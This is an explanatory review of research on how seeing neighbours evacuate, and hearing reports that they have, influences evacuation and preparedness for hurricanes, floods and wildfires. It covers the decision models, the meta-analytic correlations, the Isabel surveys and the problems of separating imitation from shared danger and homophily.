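# Social cues and descriptive norms as triggers of evacuation and preparedness

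## Why people who believe a warning still look at what others do

When officials warn of a hurricane, flood or fire, people rarely act at once, and many wait to see whether those around them act. A social cue is another person's or organization's observable behaviour, taken as a sign of whether and how to act, such as a neighbour boarding up windows or a shop closing early. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, or are believed to do. Both matter for evacuation, which people have to finish within hours or days, and for slower preparations such as storing water or bolting a house to its foundation. Among governments and companies that share a danger, including the firms that build artificial intelligence, there is a similar question of whether visible precautions by a few would lead the rest to act.

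Two days before a hurricane, a family on the American Gulf Coast may hear, understand and believe the county's evacuation order for their zone, yet not start packing. One of them might be on the phone to a sister while another follows the forecast, and every so often somebody looks out at the street. They accept that the storm is real, so they aren't in denial, but they still have several other questions to settle.

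### From hearing a warning to leaving

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, arranged decades of research on such families into a sequence of questions. The process starts with environmental cues (the sight, sound or smell of the hazard), social cues or warnings. People then have to receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it, any of which can fail. A tornado warning on an English-language radio station did not reach residents of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. The information people take in shapes their ideas about the threat, the actions they could take and the other parties involved, including how far they can trust the authorities.

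People begin to decide what to do only then. They first ask whether there is a real threat that they need to pay attention to, and believing the warning helps answer that question. They then ask whether they need to protect themselves. A family can believe the storm is coming and still think that its own house, a little higher than the last one to flood, will be fine. People who do see a need for protection still have to work out what they could do, which option is best, and whether to do it now. The last question often causes trouble because leaving costs money and disrupts work, so people put it off until the danger seems close enough to justify it. Many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute, forgetting that bad weather and traffic will slow them down.

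People who can't answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no look for more information, then return to the sequence with what they find. Lindell and Perry don't assume that everyone takes every step in order. A source with enough credibility or power can get people to leave without explaining anything. Otherwise, the more questions officials leave unanswered, the longer people search, and the search can last until it is too late to leave.

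Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend checking a warning with others before they act. According to PreventionWeb, the term comes from the sociologists Turner and Killian, who used it to describe people milling about while the group worked out how to behave. Dennis Mileti, who studied public warnings, later adopted it. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a National Academies review of research for the US government, uses the term more broadly. It includes understanding and believing the warning, seeing the threat as personal and deciding what to do, as well as searching for information and confirming it. According to the review, milling happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Families also delay leaving to pack and to wait for children to come home.

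Much of the recent evidence on milling concerns what people say they would do. In *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, British focus groups looked at simulated phone alerts. Four kinds of response made up 92% of the actions they named: preparing to evacuate, judging whether the message was true, contacting people, and clicking the link. In the survey behind *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust*, 72.5% of respondents said they were likely to seek more information from the emergency services. People may not do what they say they would, but there is also some evidence of milling in real events. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* reports that before Typhoon Ragasa reached China, people in online comment sections asked one another when it would make landfall and whether work would stop. Checking can also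 help people find out that a warning is wrong. Science Focus' *Missile threat?* reports that after Hawaii's false missile alert, 16% of survey respondents had seen and passed on a politician's tweet that the warning was a mistake.

By contrast, *A Walk in the Park?*, an experiment with weather warnings in a virtual city, found that anxiety made participants more inclined to look for information, but receiving a warning did not. The participants were in no real danger, so this hardly refutes the field research, but it suggests that people may do little checking after a warning that doesn't frighten them. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that people felt less need to search for and confirm information after longer phone alerts than after short ones, as expected if milling is an attempt to fill in missing information.

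Lindell and Perry note that confirming a warning through milling always delays people, though successful confirmation can make them more likely to comply in the end. Contact with others may also keep some people from leaving at all. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) had 2,480 people play a 75-second online game in which a disaster might strike and players could pay a dollar to exit safely. Players could signal "safe" or "danger" to their neighbours in a network, and at least one player in each group knew the truth. When the disaster was coming, no type of network got more people out than a comparison group of isolated players, and most types got fewer out. In the 20-person groups, networked players who left took about 30 seconds to do so, compared with 23 for isolated players. Reassurance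 spread faster than alarm, whether or not it was true. The networks also prevented needless exits when no disaster was coming. The game involved only small sums, and players communicated through coloured dots, whereas real neighbours can explain themselves.

Social cues can influence nearly every step of the decision. According to Mileti and Peek (2000), people define a situation partly from the behaviour of others around them. Lindell and Perry place the sight of a neighbour packing a car chiefly at the search for options, because it reminds people that they could leave. But it can also help people judge whether the danger reaches their street and whether it is time to act. A family that already believes the warning still has to answer both questions, and a forecast for the whole county is little help. People who don't see friends or neighbours preparing for a hurricane may decide not to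 prepare either, according to Florida Storms.

### Reasons to copy a neighbour

Huang (2014) found in *Households’ Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* that people who see their peers leave are more likely to leave, and that this association is strong and consistent across studies. Social psychologists had useful tools for explaining this link long before anyone surveyed evacuees from those storms.

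In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that earlier experiments had treated as one. Informational influence leads a person to copy others because their behaviour seems to be evidence of what is true. Normative influence leads a person to conform to others' expectations to gain approval or avoid standing out. The two usually occur together, and the experiment tried to separate them.

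Deutsch and Gerard borrowed a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student says which of three lines matches a fourth, after hearing the other participants, all secretly working for the experimenter, agree on a plainly wrong answer. Students followed the group into an average of 7.08 errors out of a possible 24 when they sat face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by push-button. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest mistakes, the average rose to 12.47, apparently because students now felt they owed something to their group.

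Even 5.92 errors is far more than people make when they judge alone, and Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign that the students were treating the others' answers as information. Some of the errors may have come from leftover embarrassment, since a number of students hadn't grasped that they were anonymous. Students also conformed more when they had to judge the lines from memory and felt less sure. Deutsch and Gerard suggested, without data, that other people's judgments should carry less information when those people seem just as uncertain as oneself. This could matter a good deal on a street where everyone has watched the same forecast.

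Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people in a group approve or disapprove of. People usually follow descriptive norms because common behaviour looks sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect praise or blame. The two kinds of norm therefore roughly correspond to informational and normative influence, but a norm is a fact about a group (or a belief about one), while an influence is the reason a person acts. For example, someone who does what most people do only to avoid standing out is following a descriptive norm because of normative influence.

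Neither scheme covers payoff interdependence, where other people's actions change how much a person gains or loses by acting. It is common in evacuations. Huang describes the problem around Houston, where residents of inland Harris County live along the route that people from coastal Galveston must take. If inland households leave without needing to, they can trap coastal households in the path of the storm surge.

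The game that Shirado and colleagues designed shows how such a dependence can tip a decision. Each player starts with $2 and can pay $1 to leave. A player who is still there when disaster strikes ends with nothing. Everyone else also collects 10 cents for every other player who chose correctly, a stand-in for the benefit of living among neighbours who have come through well. Let *p* be the chance of disaster and *n* the number of others who will leave. If the disaster comes, leaving beats staying by 1 + 0.1*n* dollars; if it doesn't, leaving wastes one dollar. So leaving is the better bet when

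*p*(1 + 0.1*n*) > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(2 + 0.1*n*).

For a player to leave when nobody else is leaving, the disaster has to be more likely than not, but a chance above one in three is enough when ten others are leaving. The player needn't have learned anything from those ten or care what they think.

### What the neighbour's car can mean

Across the road from the family, a neighbour starts loading suitcases into her car.

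People who see a neighbor packing her car may treat it as evidence about the storm, since her house stands no higher than theirs and she has evidently decided that it's time to leave. If so, they should come to think the storm is more dangerous, or closer, than they did before. Informational influence normally produces real changes of opinion, according to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. A neighbor who has sat out four hurricanes and is now packing should influence them more than one who leaves for every tropical storm. The neighbor's influence shouldn't depend on whether she can see them watching, and it should weaken if they find a good local flood map.

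People who believe a warning may also look to their neighbours to learn what is expected of them. When respectable people on the street leave, others may conclude that responsible parents evacuate rather than wait for the fire brigade to rescue them. They might then pack even if they privately expect the storm to weaken. This social pressure should be strong among people who know each other and weak where nobody would notice who had stayed. It could also discourage evacuation, because people whose neighbours admire riding out storms might feel a little ashamed to be seen leaving.

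A neighbour's departure can also change how hard it is for a family to stay or leave. If she owns the generator and the chainsaw, they will have nobody nearby to call once she has gone, and her car adds to the traffic on the only road north. These practical effects remain even if the family learns that she is driving to her daughter's wedding and hasn't looked at the forecast. Her packing is then no evidence about the storm or about what the street approves of, so if the family still packs faster, the practical effects are the likely reason. Their direction is harder to predict, because a filling road is a reason to leave early and, past some point, a reason not to set out at all.

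Huang's surveys of households after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita give some sign that more than one of these influences is at work. In the statistical model, social cues were linked to both the threat people expected from the storm and the obstacles they expected while evacuating. The model did not include approval. Lindell and Perry acknowledge a similar gap in research on their own model, which as of 2012 had not directly examined the subjective norm, roughly a person's sense of what the people who matter to them expect. Normative influence is therefore the one that evacuation research has examined least, but this does not mean it is weak.

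How officials can help depends on why people look at what others do. If people use their neighbours' behaviour as evidence, officials can partly replace it with better local information. A flood map won't do much for people who fear looking foolish, and if the problem is a jammed road or a lack of help, people need traffic lanes and buses.

### Seeing others act and hearing that they have

A family that sees a neighbour packing her car observes her behaviour directly. If the county texts the family that most households in the zone have already left, the message reports a descriptive norm. The National Academies count both seeing and hearing about others as social cues, but the two differ enough to need separate names. A text can cover thousands of households, while the family can see only six from its window. But the family has to trust the sender, who clearly wants it to leave, and it learns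 nothing about its own street. The neighbour's packing is hard to fake because it takes effort. However, what the family sees from its window is a small and lopsided sample, because departures are visible, while a household that has decided to stay looks just like one that hasn't decided.

A cue can even conflict with a norm, as Cialdini and colleagues tried to show in a hospital parking garage. They either littered the floor or cleared it, then left a handbill on the windscreen of each of 139 visitors, with no bin in sight. On the way to their cars, some visitors passed a person who dropped a handbill, and others passed a person who just walked by. Overall, 41% of visitors littered in the dirty garage and 11% in the clean one. Watching someone litter raised the rate from 32% to 54% in the dirty garage but lowered it from 14% to 6% in the clean one.

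Simple imitation would have produced more littering in both places. So would a change in the perceived consequences of littering, with one more handbill seeming to do little harm once somebody had spoiled the floor. Cialdini and colleagues argued that the lone litterer drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people had done. By that logic, seeing a single car leave while every other car on the street is still in its drive might remind the family how many people are staying. The evidence for this effect is thin, however. The fall from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant by itself. In a 2021 replication that FORRT's *Social Norms* describes, the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could encourage more of it.

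Shirado and colleagues tested a situation closer to evacuation. In their main experiment, players saw only signals and did not know who had left. In follow-up games, some players could see their neighbours leave, and others could keep signalling after leaving themselves. The extra information raised successful evacuations in one type of network and false alarms in another. Players in these networks were still less likely overall to leave than people deciding alone, perhaps because seeing who had left also showed them who had stayed.

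## Evidence that households leave when their neighbours leave

Surveys after real hurricanes show a more regular pattern than the online game did. In 1991 Baker reviewed 15 studies of 12 hurricanes, carried out between 1960 and 1990, to see what distinguished the households that left from those that stayed. Age, income and other demographic characteristics mostly did not predict who left. Official notices were the best predictor. The danger of the area, living in a mobile home, people's own sense of risk and the severity of the storm were also good predictors, as were two social cues, seeing peers leave and seeing businesses close.

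Baker gave no average across the studies, but *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) did, using a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies and gives larger ones more weight. It covered 38 studies of what people did when a real hurricane approached and 11 of what people said they would do in an imagined one. Other people's behaviour was again among the factors consistently linked to leaving, along with official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risky area, visible storm conditions and the expectation of serious harm. The figures for each cue below come from an earlier version that Huang completed in 2014, which covered 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of imagined ones.

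Eight studies of actual hurricanes, with a total of 3,729 respondents, measured whether people saw peers evacuating. Seeing peers evacuate had an average correlation of .32 with leaving (95% confidence interval .24 to .40). All eight correlations were positive and significant, ranging from .24 to .49. Only two studies, with 1,069 respondents, looked at businesses closing. The average correlation with leaving was .20 (interval .12 to .28), but Huang required at least six studies before drawing conclusions, so this figure is weak evidence.

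The average for official warnings was .36 (.31 to .42) across 16 studies, with individual results ranging from about zero to .64. Seeing peers leave therefore predicts evacuation nearly as well as an official warning does, and its results vary less between studies. Some studies reported simple correlations, while others reported regression results that allow for other factors. Among those with simple correlations, the order reverses, with averages of .35 for peers (five studies) and .25 for official warnings (seven). These were different studies of different storms, so they don't reliably show which is the better predictor.

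Where people get their information appears to be a weak predictor of whether they leave. Relying on peers for information had an average correlation with leaving of only .11 (.05 to .17), and just two of nine studies found a significant link. One plausible reason is that people who ask their family for news may reach relatives who are staying. The correlations for relying on the authorities and on the news media were .02 and .03, neither distinguishable from zero.

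### From correlations to evacuation rates

Correlations are hard to picture, but for two yes-or-no facts they convert easily into rates. Let *p* be the share of all households that leave and *q* the share that receive some cue, such as seeing peers go. If *r* is the correlation between the two, then

gap in evacuation rates = *r* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*)].

When half of the households leave and half receive the cue, the square root equals one, so the gap is *r*. The table applies this to Huang's averages.

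| Cue | Studies | Average *r* (95% interval) | Leave without the cue | Leave with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | .36 (.31 to .42) | 32% | 68% |
| Seeing peers evacuate | 8 | .32 (.24 to .40) | 34% | 66% |
| Seeing businesses close | 2 | .20 (.12 to .28) | 40% | 60% |
| Relying on peers for information | 9 | .11 (.05 to .17) | 44.5% | 55.5% |

On these figures, in a town of 1,000 households where 500 see peers leaving, 330 of those 500 would leave, compared with 170 of the other 500. That is a large difference by the standards of social science, but 170 of the households that see peers leaving would still stay.

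The table assumes an even split for convenience. If half the town leaves but only one household in ten sees a peer go, the same correlation of .32 implies that 98% of those who saw it leave, compared with 45% of the rest. The table also treats each cue as either present or absent, whereas respondents to Huang's questionnaire on Hurricanes Katrina and Rita reported how far they had considered the sight of peers leaving when they decided whether to leave. Someone who saw peers leave but disregarded it would have given a low answer.

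Phone records provide actual evacuation rates to compare with the top row of the table. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) followed 807,623 smartphone users in Florida as Hurricane Irma approached. In zones under a mandatory order 58% left home, compared with 34% under a voluntary order and 33% where there was no order. The gap of 25 points between mandatory zones and places with no order is smaller than the 36 points in the table. People who left without an order may have been responding to the forecast or to one another, but location records can't separate those reasons.

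### Streets in North Carolina

Hurricane Isabel hit the coast of North Carolina in September 2003 as a Category 2 storm. *Factors Associated With Evacuation From Hurricane Isabel in North Carolina, 2003* (Horney, MacDonald and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 570 households, chosen at random within flood zones in three counties. Overall, 28% had evacuated. The rate was 18% among those who said none of their neighbours had evacuated, 39% among those who said some had, and 84% among those who said most or all had, although this last group included only 49 households.

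The correlation was .34, very close to Huang's average. In the "some" and "most or all" groups combined, 52% left, compared with 18% of the rest, which matches the gap of about 34 points that the formula predicts. The paper's abstract lists neighbours' evacuation among the factors associated with staying, but its counts show the reverse. After adjusting for the type of home and whether the household had an evacuation plan, Horney and colleagues estimated a gap of 46 points. This is odd because such adjustments usually shrink a gap, so the raw counts are the safer guide.

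An evacuation order had a similar link with leaving. Among people who believed an order covered their home, 58% left, compared with 24% of those who believed none did. People's ratings of their own risk of flood or wind damage had no significant link with leaving. This is surprising because most studies find that people who feel more at risk are more likely to go. The interviews took place in 2008, almost five years after the storm, and people may have remembered which houses stood empty better than how frightened they had been.

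Other reviews cover peers much less. In *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017) reviewed 83 papers on hurricanes, floods, tsunamis, fires and volcanoes. Their findings include friends and family as a source of warnings, but not the sight of other people leaving. The Isabel survey was one of the 83 papers, so the omission reflects how they sorted the results, not a finding that peers make no difference. Their review is more useful as a caution about the whole field, because only two studies had questioned people before a disaster and again afterwards, and more than 60% either had a response rate below 50% or didn't report one.

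*Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021) pooled 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018. It found that leaving was statistically associated with living in a mobile home, perceiving a risk, being female and being Hispanic. The list includes neither peers nor official orders, but nearly every other review ranks official orders at or near the top, so neither absence is strong evidence against an effect.

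### Wildfires

Fires move faster than hurricanes and often leave people little time to see what their neighbours are doing, and the evidence on neighbours' influence is correspondingly more limited. The boldest claim comes from a news report, *When are wildfire evacuations most dangerous?*, in which Bassler wrote that the presence of other vehicles on the evacuation routes was the strongest motivator of when people decided to evacuate, whether early or late.

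In *Driving behaviour during flood and bushfire emergency evacuations*, Fazeli, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would drive through a hazard, rather than when they would leave home. They asked 550 Australians about a road affected by a bushfire and another 700 about a flooded road. Each person judged eight hypothetical scenarios, which varied the severity of the hazard, whether other drivers were going through, the person's familiarity with the road, the car's capability, the time pressure, and whether a passenger was for or against driving through.

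Seeing others drive through a bushfire multiplied the odds of driving on by 2.47 (interval 2.00 to 3.05), which would raise a one-in-five chance to almost two in five. For floods, the figure was 2.57. Seeing others drive through encouraged people more than any other factor, but an intense fire had a larger effect, cutting the odds by about 84%. Fazeli and colleagues worry about people following others into danger, which is nearly the opposite of a family leaving in good time because they saw a neighbour's packed car.

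They also collected 116 bushfire videos and 183 flood videos that drivers had posted on YouTube. Other vehicles were on the road in 64% of the bushfire videos and 69% of the flood videos. Fazeli and colleagues take this as support for peer influence, but the support is weak. The collection has no drivers who turned back to compare with, and in 30% of the bushfire videos the vehicle was a fire truck, whose crew was presumably not following the traffic. One result from the flood videos points the other way. Severely deep water appeared in 27% of the videos where no other vehicles were driving, compared with about 3% of those where others were. Perhaps lone drivers had nobody ahead to show them how deep the water was, but it is equally possible that most people had already looked at the deepest roads and stayed away.

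Newer studies of fires mostly track phones and social media accounts, which record where people went but not what they saw before leaving. *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* (2025) used location data from more than 200,000 devices in Colorado from the months around the Marshall Fire of December 2021. It found that homophily, the tendency of people to gravitate towards others like themselves, helped to predict where evacuees went and whether they stayed away for long. This finding concerns other people's influence on evacuees after they had left home. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) examined how compliance with evacuation orders varied with distance in the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles in January 2025. Such data could in principle show whether one household's departure tends to precede the next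 one's, but researchers would have to link them to individual streets and track departures by the minute. For now, the argument that people leave a wildfire because their neighbours do rests mainly on analogy with hurricanes.

### When the neighbours stay

In the Isabel survey, 82% of the 393 people who said that none of their neighbours had left also stayed. If households take cues from their neighbours, then seeing them stay encourages a household to stay too, and in most hurricanes far more households see their neighbours stay than see them leave.

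Horney and colleagues suspected that strong local ties might discourage people from evacuating, and several of their results are consistent with this. People who attended church were less likely to have left than people who didn't (25% versus 36%). Members of business or civic clubs were even less likely to have left (13%), though there were only 52 of them. The evacuation rate was about one percentage point lower for each extra point on a 20-point scale of trust and closeness among neighbours. People who volunteered after the storm were also less likely to have left, but that may only be because those who stayed were there to help.

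How ties would do this is less clear. In some places it looks like normative influence. Horney and colleagues cite research on the 1997 Red River floods in Canada, where the town of Rosenort had the most civic involvement of the communities studied. It prepared well for the flood, but residents who had decided to stay then pressured the others, and many ignored a mandatory evacuation order. Some survivors of Hurricane Katrina, interviewed in the Houston Astrodome, had owned a car and had enough money to leave. They spoke of responsibilities to the people around them and of trusting their own circle over the authorities. Close ties between neighbours can also make staying more attractive, since people expect help if their homes are damaged. This is payoff interdependence, and it would keep people at home even if nobody thought less of those who left.

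Social ties can also lead people to leave. During Hurricane Floyd in 1999, neighbours in eastern North Carolina knocked on doors at night to wake people who had thought their homes were safe from the rising water. Families with relatives outside the danger area are more likely to leave, apparently because someone offers them a place to stay, which disaster researchers call "evacuation by invitation". Where the relatives live therefore matters a good deal, because a relative nearby who refuses to leave is a reason to stay.

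This may be why studies that measure only how many friends people have, or how varied those friends are, find little connection with evacuation. Physics World's *Community spirit led to people staying put during Hurricane Matthew* describes an October 2016 survey in which Collins and colleagues questioned 62 evacuees at a motorway rest stop in Florida and, outside two shops, 70 people who had stayed. Neither the density nor the diversity of a person's social connections predicted who had left. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up, and people at a rest stop are not a random sample. *Evacuation behavior measured during an evacuation order* took a similar approach to Hurricane Irma and added a third measure, how far people felt they could depend on their connections. None of the three measures records the most useful information, whether the friends themselves stayed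 or left.

Strong ties plausibly make people more likely to do whatever those they are close to are doing. Isabel was a moderate storm and 72% of households stayed, so people in that survey who were close to their neighbours were mostly close to people who stayed. In a storm that led most households to evacuate, the same closeness might be associated with leaving. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

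### Whose departure, how near and how early

Relatives probably count for more than neighbours. *Protection or Peril of Following the Crowd in a Pandemic-Concurrent Flood Evacuation* (2022) reports from earlier work that family relationships typically influence evacuation more strongly than community relationships, though the study it cites for this dates from 1979. The Australian driving scenarios give a small counterexample. A passenger who favoured driving on through a bushfire multiplied the odds of doing so by only 1.36, compared with 2.47 for unknown drivers on the road ahead, and in the flood scenarios the passenger made no significant difference. Strangers already on the road show that somebody is willing to try it, which a passenger's opinion does not. Similarly, in the hurricane studies, seeing peers act predicted evacuation far better than consulting them for information. A closed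 supermarket seems to be a weaker cue than a departing friend, but the evidence on shops is too slight to rank them with confidence.

In the Isabel survey, evacuation increased more between "some" neighbours leaving and "most or all" leaving than between "none" and "some". Streets that empty completely are often those most at risk of flooding, which may explain part of the larger increase, so the result does not establish that one or two early leavers have little effect.

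Almost no research has tested whether people are influenced more by those who live closest to them. Huang's questionnaire counted friends, relatives, neighbours and co-workers all as peers, while Horney and colleagues asked about neighbours in particular, and the correlations were almost the same (.32 on average across the pooled studies and .34 in the Isabel survey). This gives no evidence that next-door neighbours have a special influence, but the comparison is crude. A study that asked the same people about their next-door neighbours, the rest of their street and their friends across town would be more informative than further surveys about "peers".

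Friends and relatives may carry most weight in the day or so before an evacuation order, when households have little more than a forecast. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (2015) compared people who saw only a forecast with people who received an evacuation order. Intentions to leave were stronger among people who relied on personal sources for hurricane news in the forecast group, and among those who relied on public sources in the group with an order. However, the study measured intentions, and it asked where people get their news, which is a poor proxy for what they see, as the hurricane studies found.

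Horney and colleagues asked how many neighbours had left but not when, so the first and last households to leave a street could have given the same answer. Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing evacuees on the road, as the Matthew and Irma teams did, and asking them which houses were already empty when they set off.

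## Whether neighbours' departures cause evacuation or only accompany it

The average correlation of .32 between seeing peers leave and leaving oneself could come from imitation, shared danger, or both. Neighbours face the same river and forecast, and often the same evacuation order, so a household that leaves at noon may only have reacted faster to these than one that leaves at three. Even if interviewers at a motorway rest stop found out which houses were already empty when each evacuee set off, they would know who left first, but not whether the early departures led anyone else to go.

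Economists call a version of this difficulty the reflection problem, because it is hard to tell whether a group's behaviour changes its members' behaviour or is just the sum of it. Manski (1993) named the problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* and distinguished three reasons why people in a group might act alike. With an endogenous effect, a household becomes more likely to leave because others on its street are leaving. With a contextual effect, the neighbours' characteristics influence the household, whatever the neighbours do. A family whose neighbours are retired nurses who have talked about storm surges for years might be readier to go, even if the nurses stay. With a correlated effect, households act alike because they face the same circumstances or happen to have similar traits. They may all live on low ground, or the same sheriff's deputy may have knocked on every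 door.

If there is an endogenous effect, officials who persuade one family to leave will also cause some of its neighbours to leave. Persuading that family won't change what the neighbours do if households on the street act alike only for contextual or correlated reasons.

### A model of one street

Economists usually combine these effects in a "linear-in-means" model. For one household on one street,

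*y* = *a* + *bm* + *cx* + *dX* + *u* + *e*.

- *y* is 1 if the household leaves and 0 if it stays.
- *m* is the share of the street that leaves, and *b* is the endogenous effect, the rise in a household's chance of leaving as *m* goes from 0 to 1.
- *x* is a fact about the household, say 1 if its house is on low ground and 0 if not, and *c* is the effect of that fact.
- *X* is the share of houses on the street that are on low ground, and *d* is the contextual effect.
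- *u* is anything the whole street shares that researchers haven't measured, such as a view of the river. This is the correlated effect.
- *e* covers the household's own quirks, which average out to zero across the street.
- *a* is the chance of leaving when everything else is zero.

To begin with, suppose there is no correlated effect, so *u* is zero. Averaging the equation over the street turns *y* into *m* and *x* into *X*, which gives

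*m* = *a* + *bm* + (*c* + *d*)*X*, and so *m* = [*a* + (*c* + *d*)*X*] / (1 − *b*).

The street's evacuation rate is therefore just *X* on a different scale. A regression that includes both *m* and *X* contains the same information twice and can't divide the credit between them. Dropping *m* doesn't help either. Putting the expression for *m* back into the first equation gives

*y* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + *cx* + [(*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*)]*X* + *e*.

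The data give only three numbers (the constant, the slope on *x* and the slope on *X*), but the model has four unknowns. If both slopes are 0.2, strong imitation with no contextual effect (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 0) and a contextual effect with no imitation (*b* = 0, *d* = 0.2) both fit perfectly.

Researchers who assume that *d* is zero can sometimes work out *b*, but Manski (1991), an earlier draft of the article, sets conditions on this. The method fails if every street is either entirely on low ground or entirely on high ground, because *x* and *X* are then the same. It also fails if every street has the same mix, because *X* then never varies. Researchers also need to know in advance whom people compare themselves with, because they can't infer it from behaviour, which is a problem for evacuation studies that ask only about "peers".

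Unmeasured shared circumstances add further bias. If residents of some streets can see the river rising, those streets will have high evacuation rates and each resident will have a high chance of leaving, so *b* will include the effect of the river. The crudest test regresses each household's decision on the average for its street, with no other variables. The slope is always exactly 1, because on streets where 70% of households left, the average household had a 70% chance of having left. This would look like perfect imitation even if the residents had never met.

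Manski took no position on whether social effects are common. Economists have often dismissed them, while sociologists have often assumed they exist. Manski thought both views could persist because data on behaviour could rarely disprove either.

### Two streets with the same evacuation rate

A survey that asked people whether they had left and how many of their neighbours had left could get much the same answers whether or not neighbours influenced each other. For example, 60 of 100 households might leave on each of two streets. On Mill Street, nobody can see the water, and each household's chance of leaving is 30% plus half the share of the street that leaves (*b* = 0.5). The share that leaves, *m*, settles where *m* = 0.3 + 0.5*m*, which is 60%. On River Street, everyone can see the flood, and each household has a 60% chance of leaving regardless of what the others do (*b* = 0).

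Now suppose the county sends buses, which raise every household's own chance of leaving by 10 percentage points. On River Street the rate rises from 60% to 70%. On Mill Street the first 10 extra departures lead to 5 more, those 5 lead to 2.5 more, and so on:

10 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + ...) = 10 / (1 − *b*) = 20.

The rate on Mill Street therefore rises to 80%. Economists call 1/(1 − *b*) the social multiplier.

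| Endogenous effect *b* | Social multiplier | Total extra departures per 100 prompted directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 111 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 |

If a county can pay for buses on only one street, it should send them to Mill Street, where each extra evacuee costs half as much. But a false rumour that the storm has turned away would also keep twice as many people there from leaving. Neighbours' influence on one another would also enlarge unnecessary evacuations from inland areas.

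None of the hurricane surveys estimates *b*. As a rough illustration, if the pooled correlation were due entirely to imitation and *b* were 0.32, every 100 households that officials persuaded to leave would lead another 47 to leave. If only a third of the correlation were due to imitation, they would lead about 12 more to leave. The model is also only an approximation. With *b* at 0.75, it predicts that 120% of Mill Street's households would leave, so the effect of each further departure must shrink at some point.

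Planners already use the correlation. The *Southeast Texas Hurricane Evacuation Study* (2025), a joint project of federal and state agencies and Texas A&M University, lists seeing peers evacuate among the things that motivate people to leave. Some computer simulations assume that one household's decision to leave causes others to follow. The review *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023) describes a model in which households leave once a set percentage of the households in their social network have decided to. Such a model can show what would happen if people imitated each other, but its results aren't evidence that they do, because the programmers built the imitation in.

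### Friends who would have left anyway

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates a related problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend's example inspired you. But you could also have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which comes from the same thrill-seeking that makes you both jump. Or you might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, as it collapses. Holding your friend back would keep you from jumping only if your friend's behaviour influences yours.

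The roller-coaster case is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Suppose cautious people befriend each other and nobody has measured caution. A woman's early departure then suggests that she is cautious, which makes her friend more likely to be cautious too, and so more likely to leave. Her departure predicts her friend's even if the friend never hears about it. Knowing who left first doesn't rule this out, because the more cautious of the two will tend to leave first anyway.

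Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong assumptions, purely observational data cannot be used to separate influence from homophily on an unmeasured trait. Adjusting for measured traits works only if they capture everything that shapes both the behaviour and the friendship, or at least everything relevant to one of the two. They point out that even a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics could have missed a relevant one.

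*Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* used phone records from the Marshall Fire in Colorado and found higher evacuation rates close to the fire and along its path, which is what a shared danger would produce. But people who usually spread their time over many places were also more likely to leave. Hurricane surveys don't usually ask about this habit, and friends may well share it. The finding needs some caution because the researchers counted people as evacuees if they spent most of the next three nights away from their home area. The fire began on 30 December, so some of them may have been away for New Year.

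People choose their friends more freely than their neighbours, so homophily is probably the bigger problem in studies of friends, and shared danger in studies of neighbours. Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In simulations, Shalizi and Thomas found that a trait with no effect of its own could predict behaviour well if people with the trait mostly knew and copied one another. Churchgoers were less likely than other people to have evacuated for Hurricane Isabel, but they might have been copying friends from church who stayed, even if churchgoing itself had no effect.

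### What people remember and what they notice

Surveys taken after a storm can also count departures that came after the respondent's own decision. The first family to leave a street has seen nobody go, but if it later learns that most of the street emptied, it may tell an interviewer that most of its neighbours evacuated. This would inflate the correlation even if everyone's memory were perfect. Memory may be a further problem in the Isabel interviews, which took place almost five years after the storm.

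Questioning people beforehand avoids some of this. On PreventionWeb, the psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver describes a survey of more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall, repeated four to six weeks later. In the initial analyses, people's own sense of risk best predicted who would leave. This is consistent with a large role for private judgement, but people can also get their sense of risk from watching their neighbours.

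Asking people why they left may not reveal whether their neighbours' departures influenced them. In studies of self-rated reasons that Huang reviewed, most respondents said they did not rely on information from peers, whereas the pooled correlation between relying on peers and leaving was small but positive. Huang left self-ratings out of the meta-analysis, partly because psychologists have found that people have poor insight into the causes of their own behaviour, and partly because surveys had generally asked only evacuees why they left and only those who stayed why they stayed, so the two groups could not be compared.

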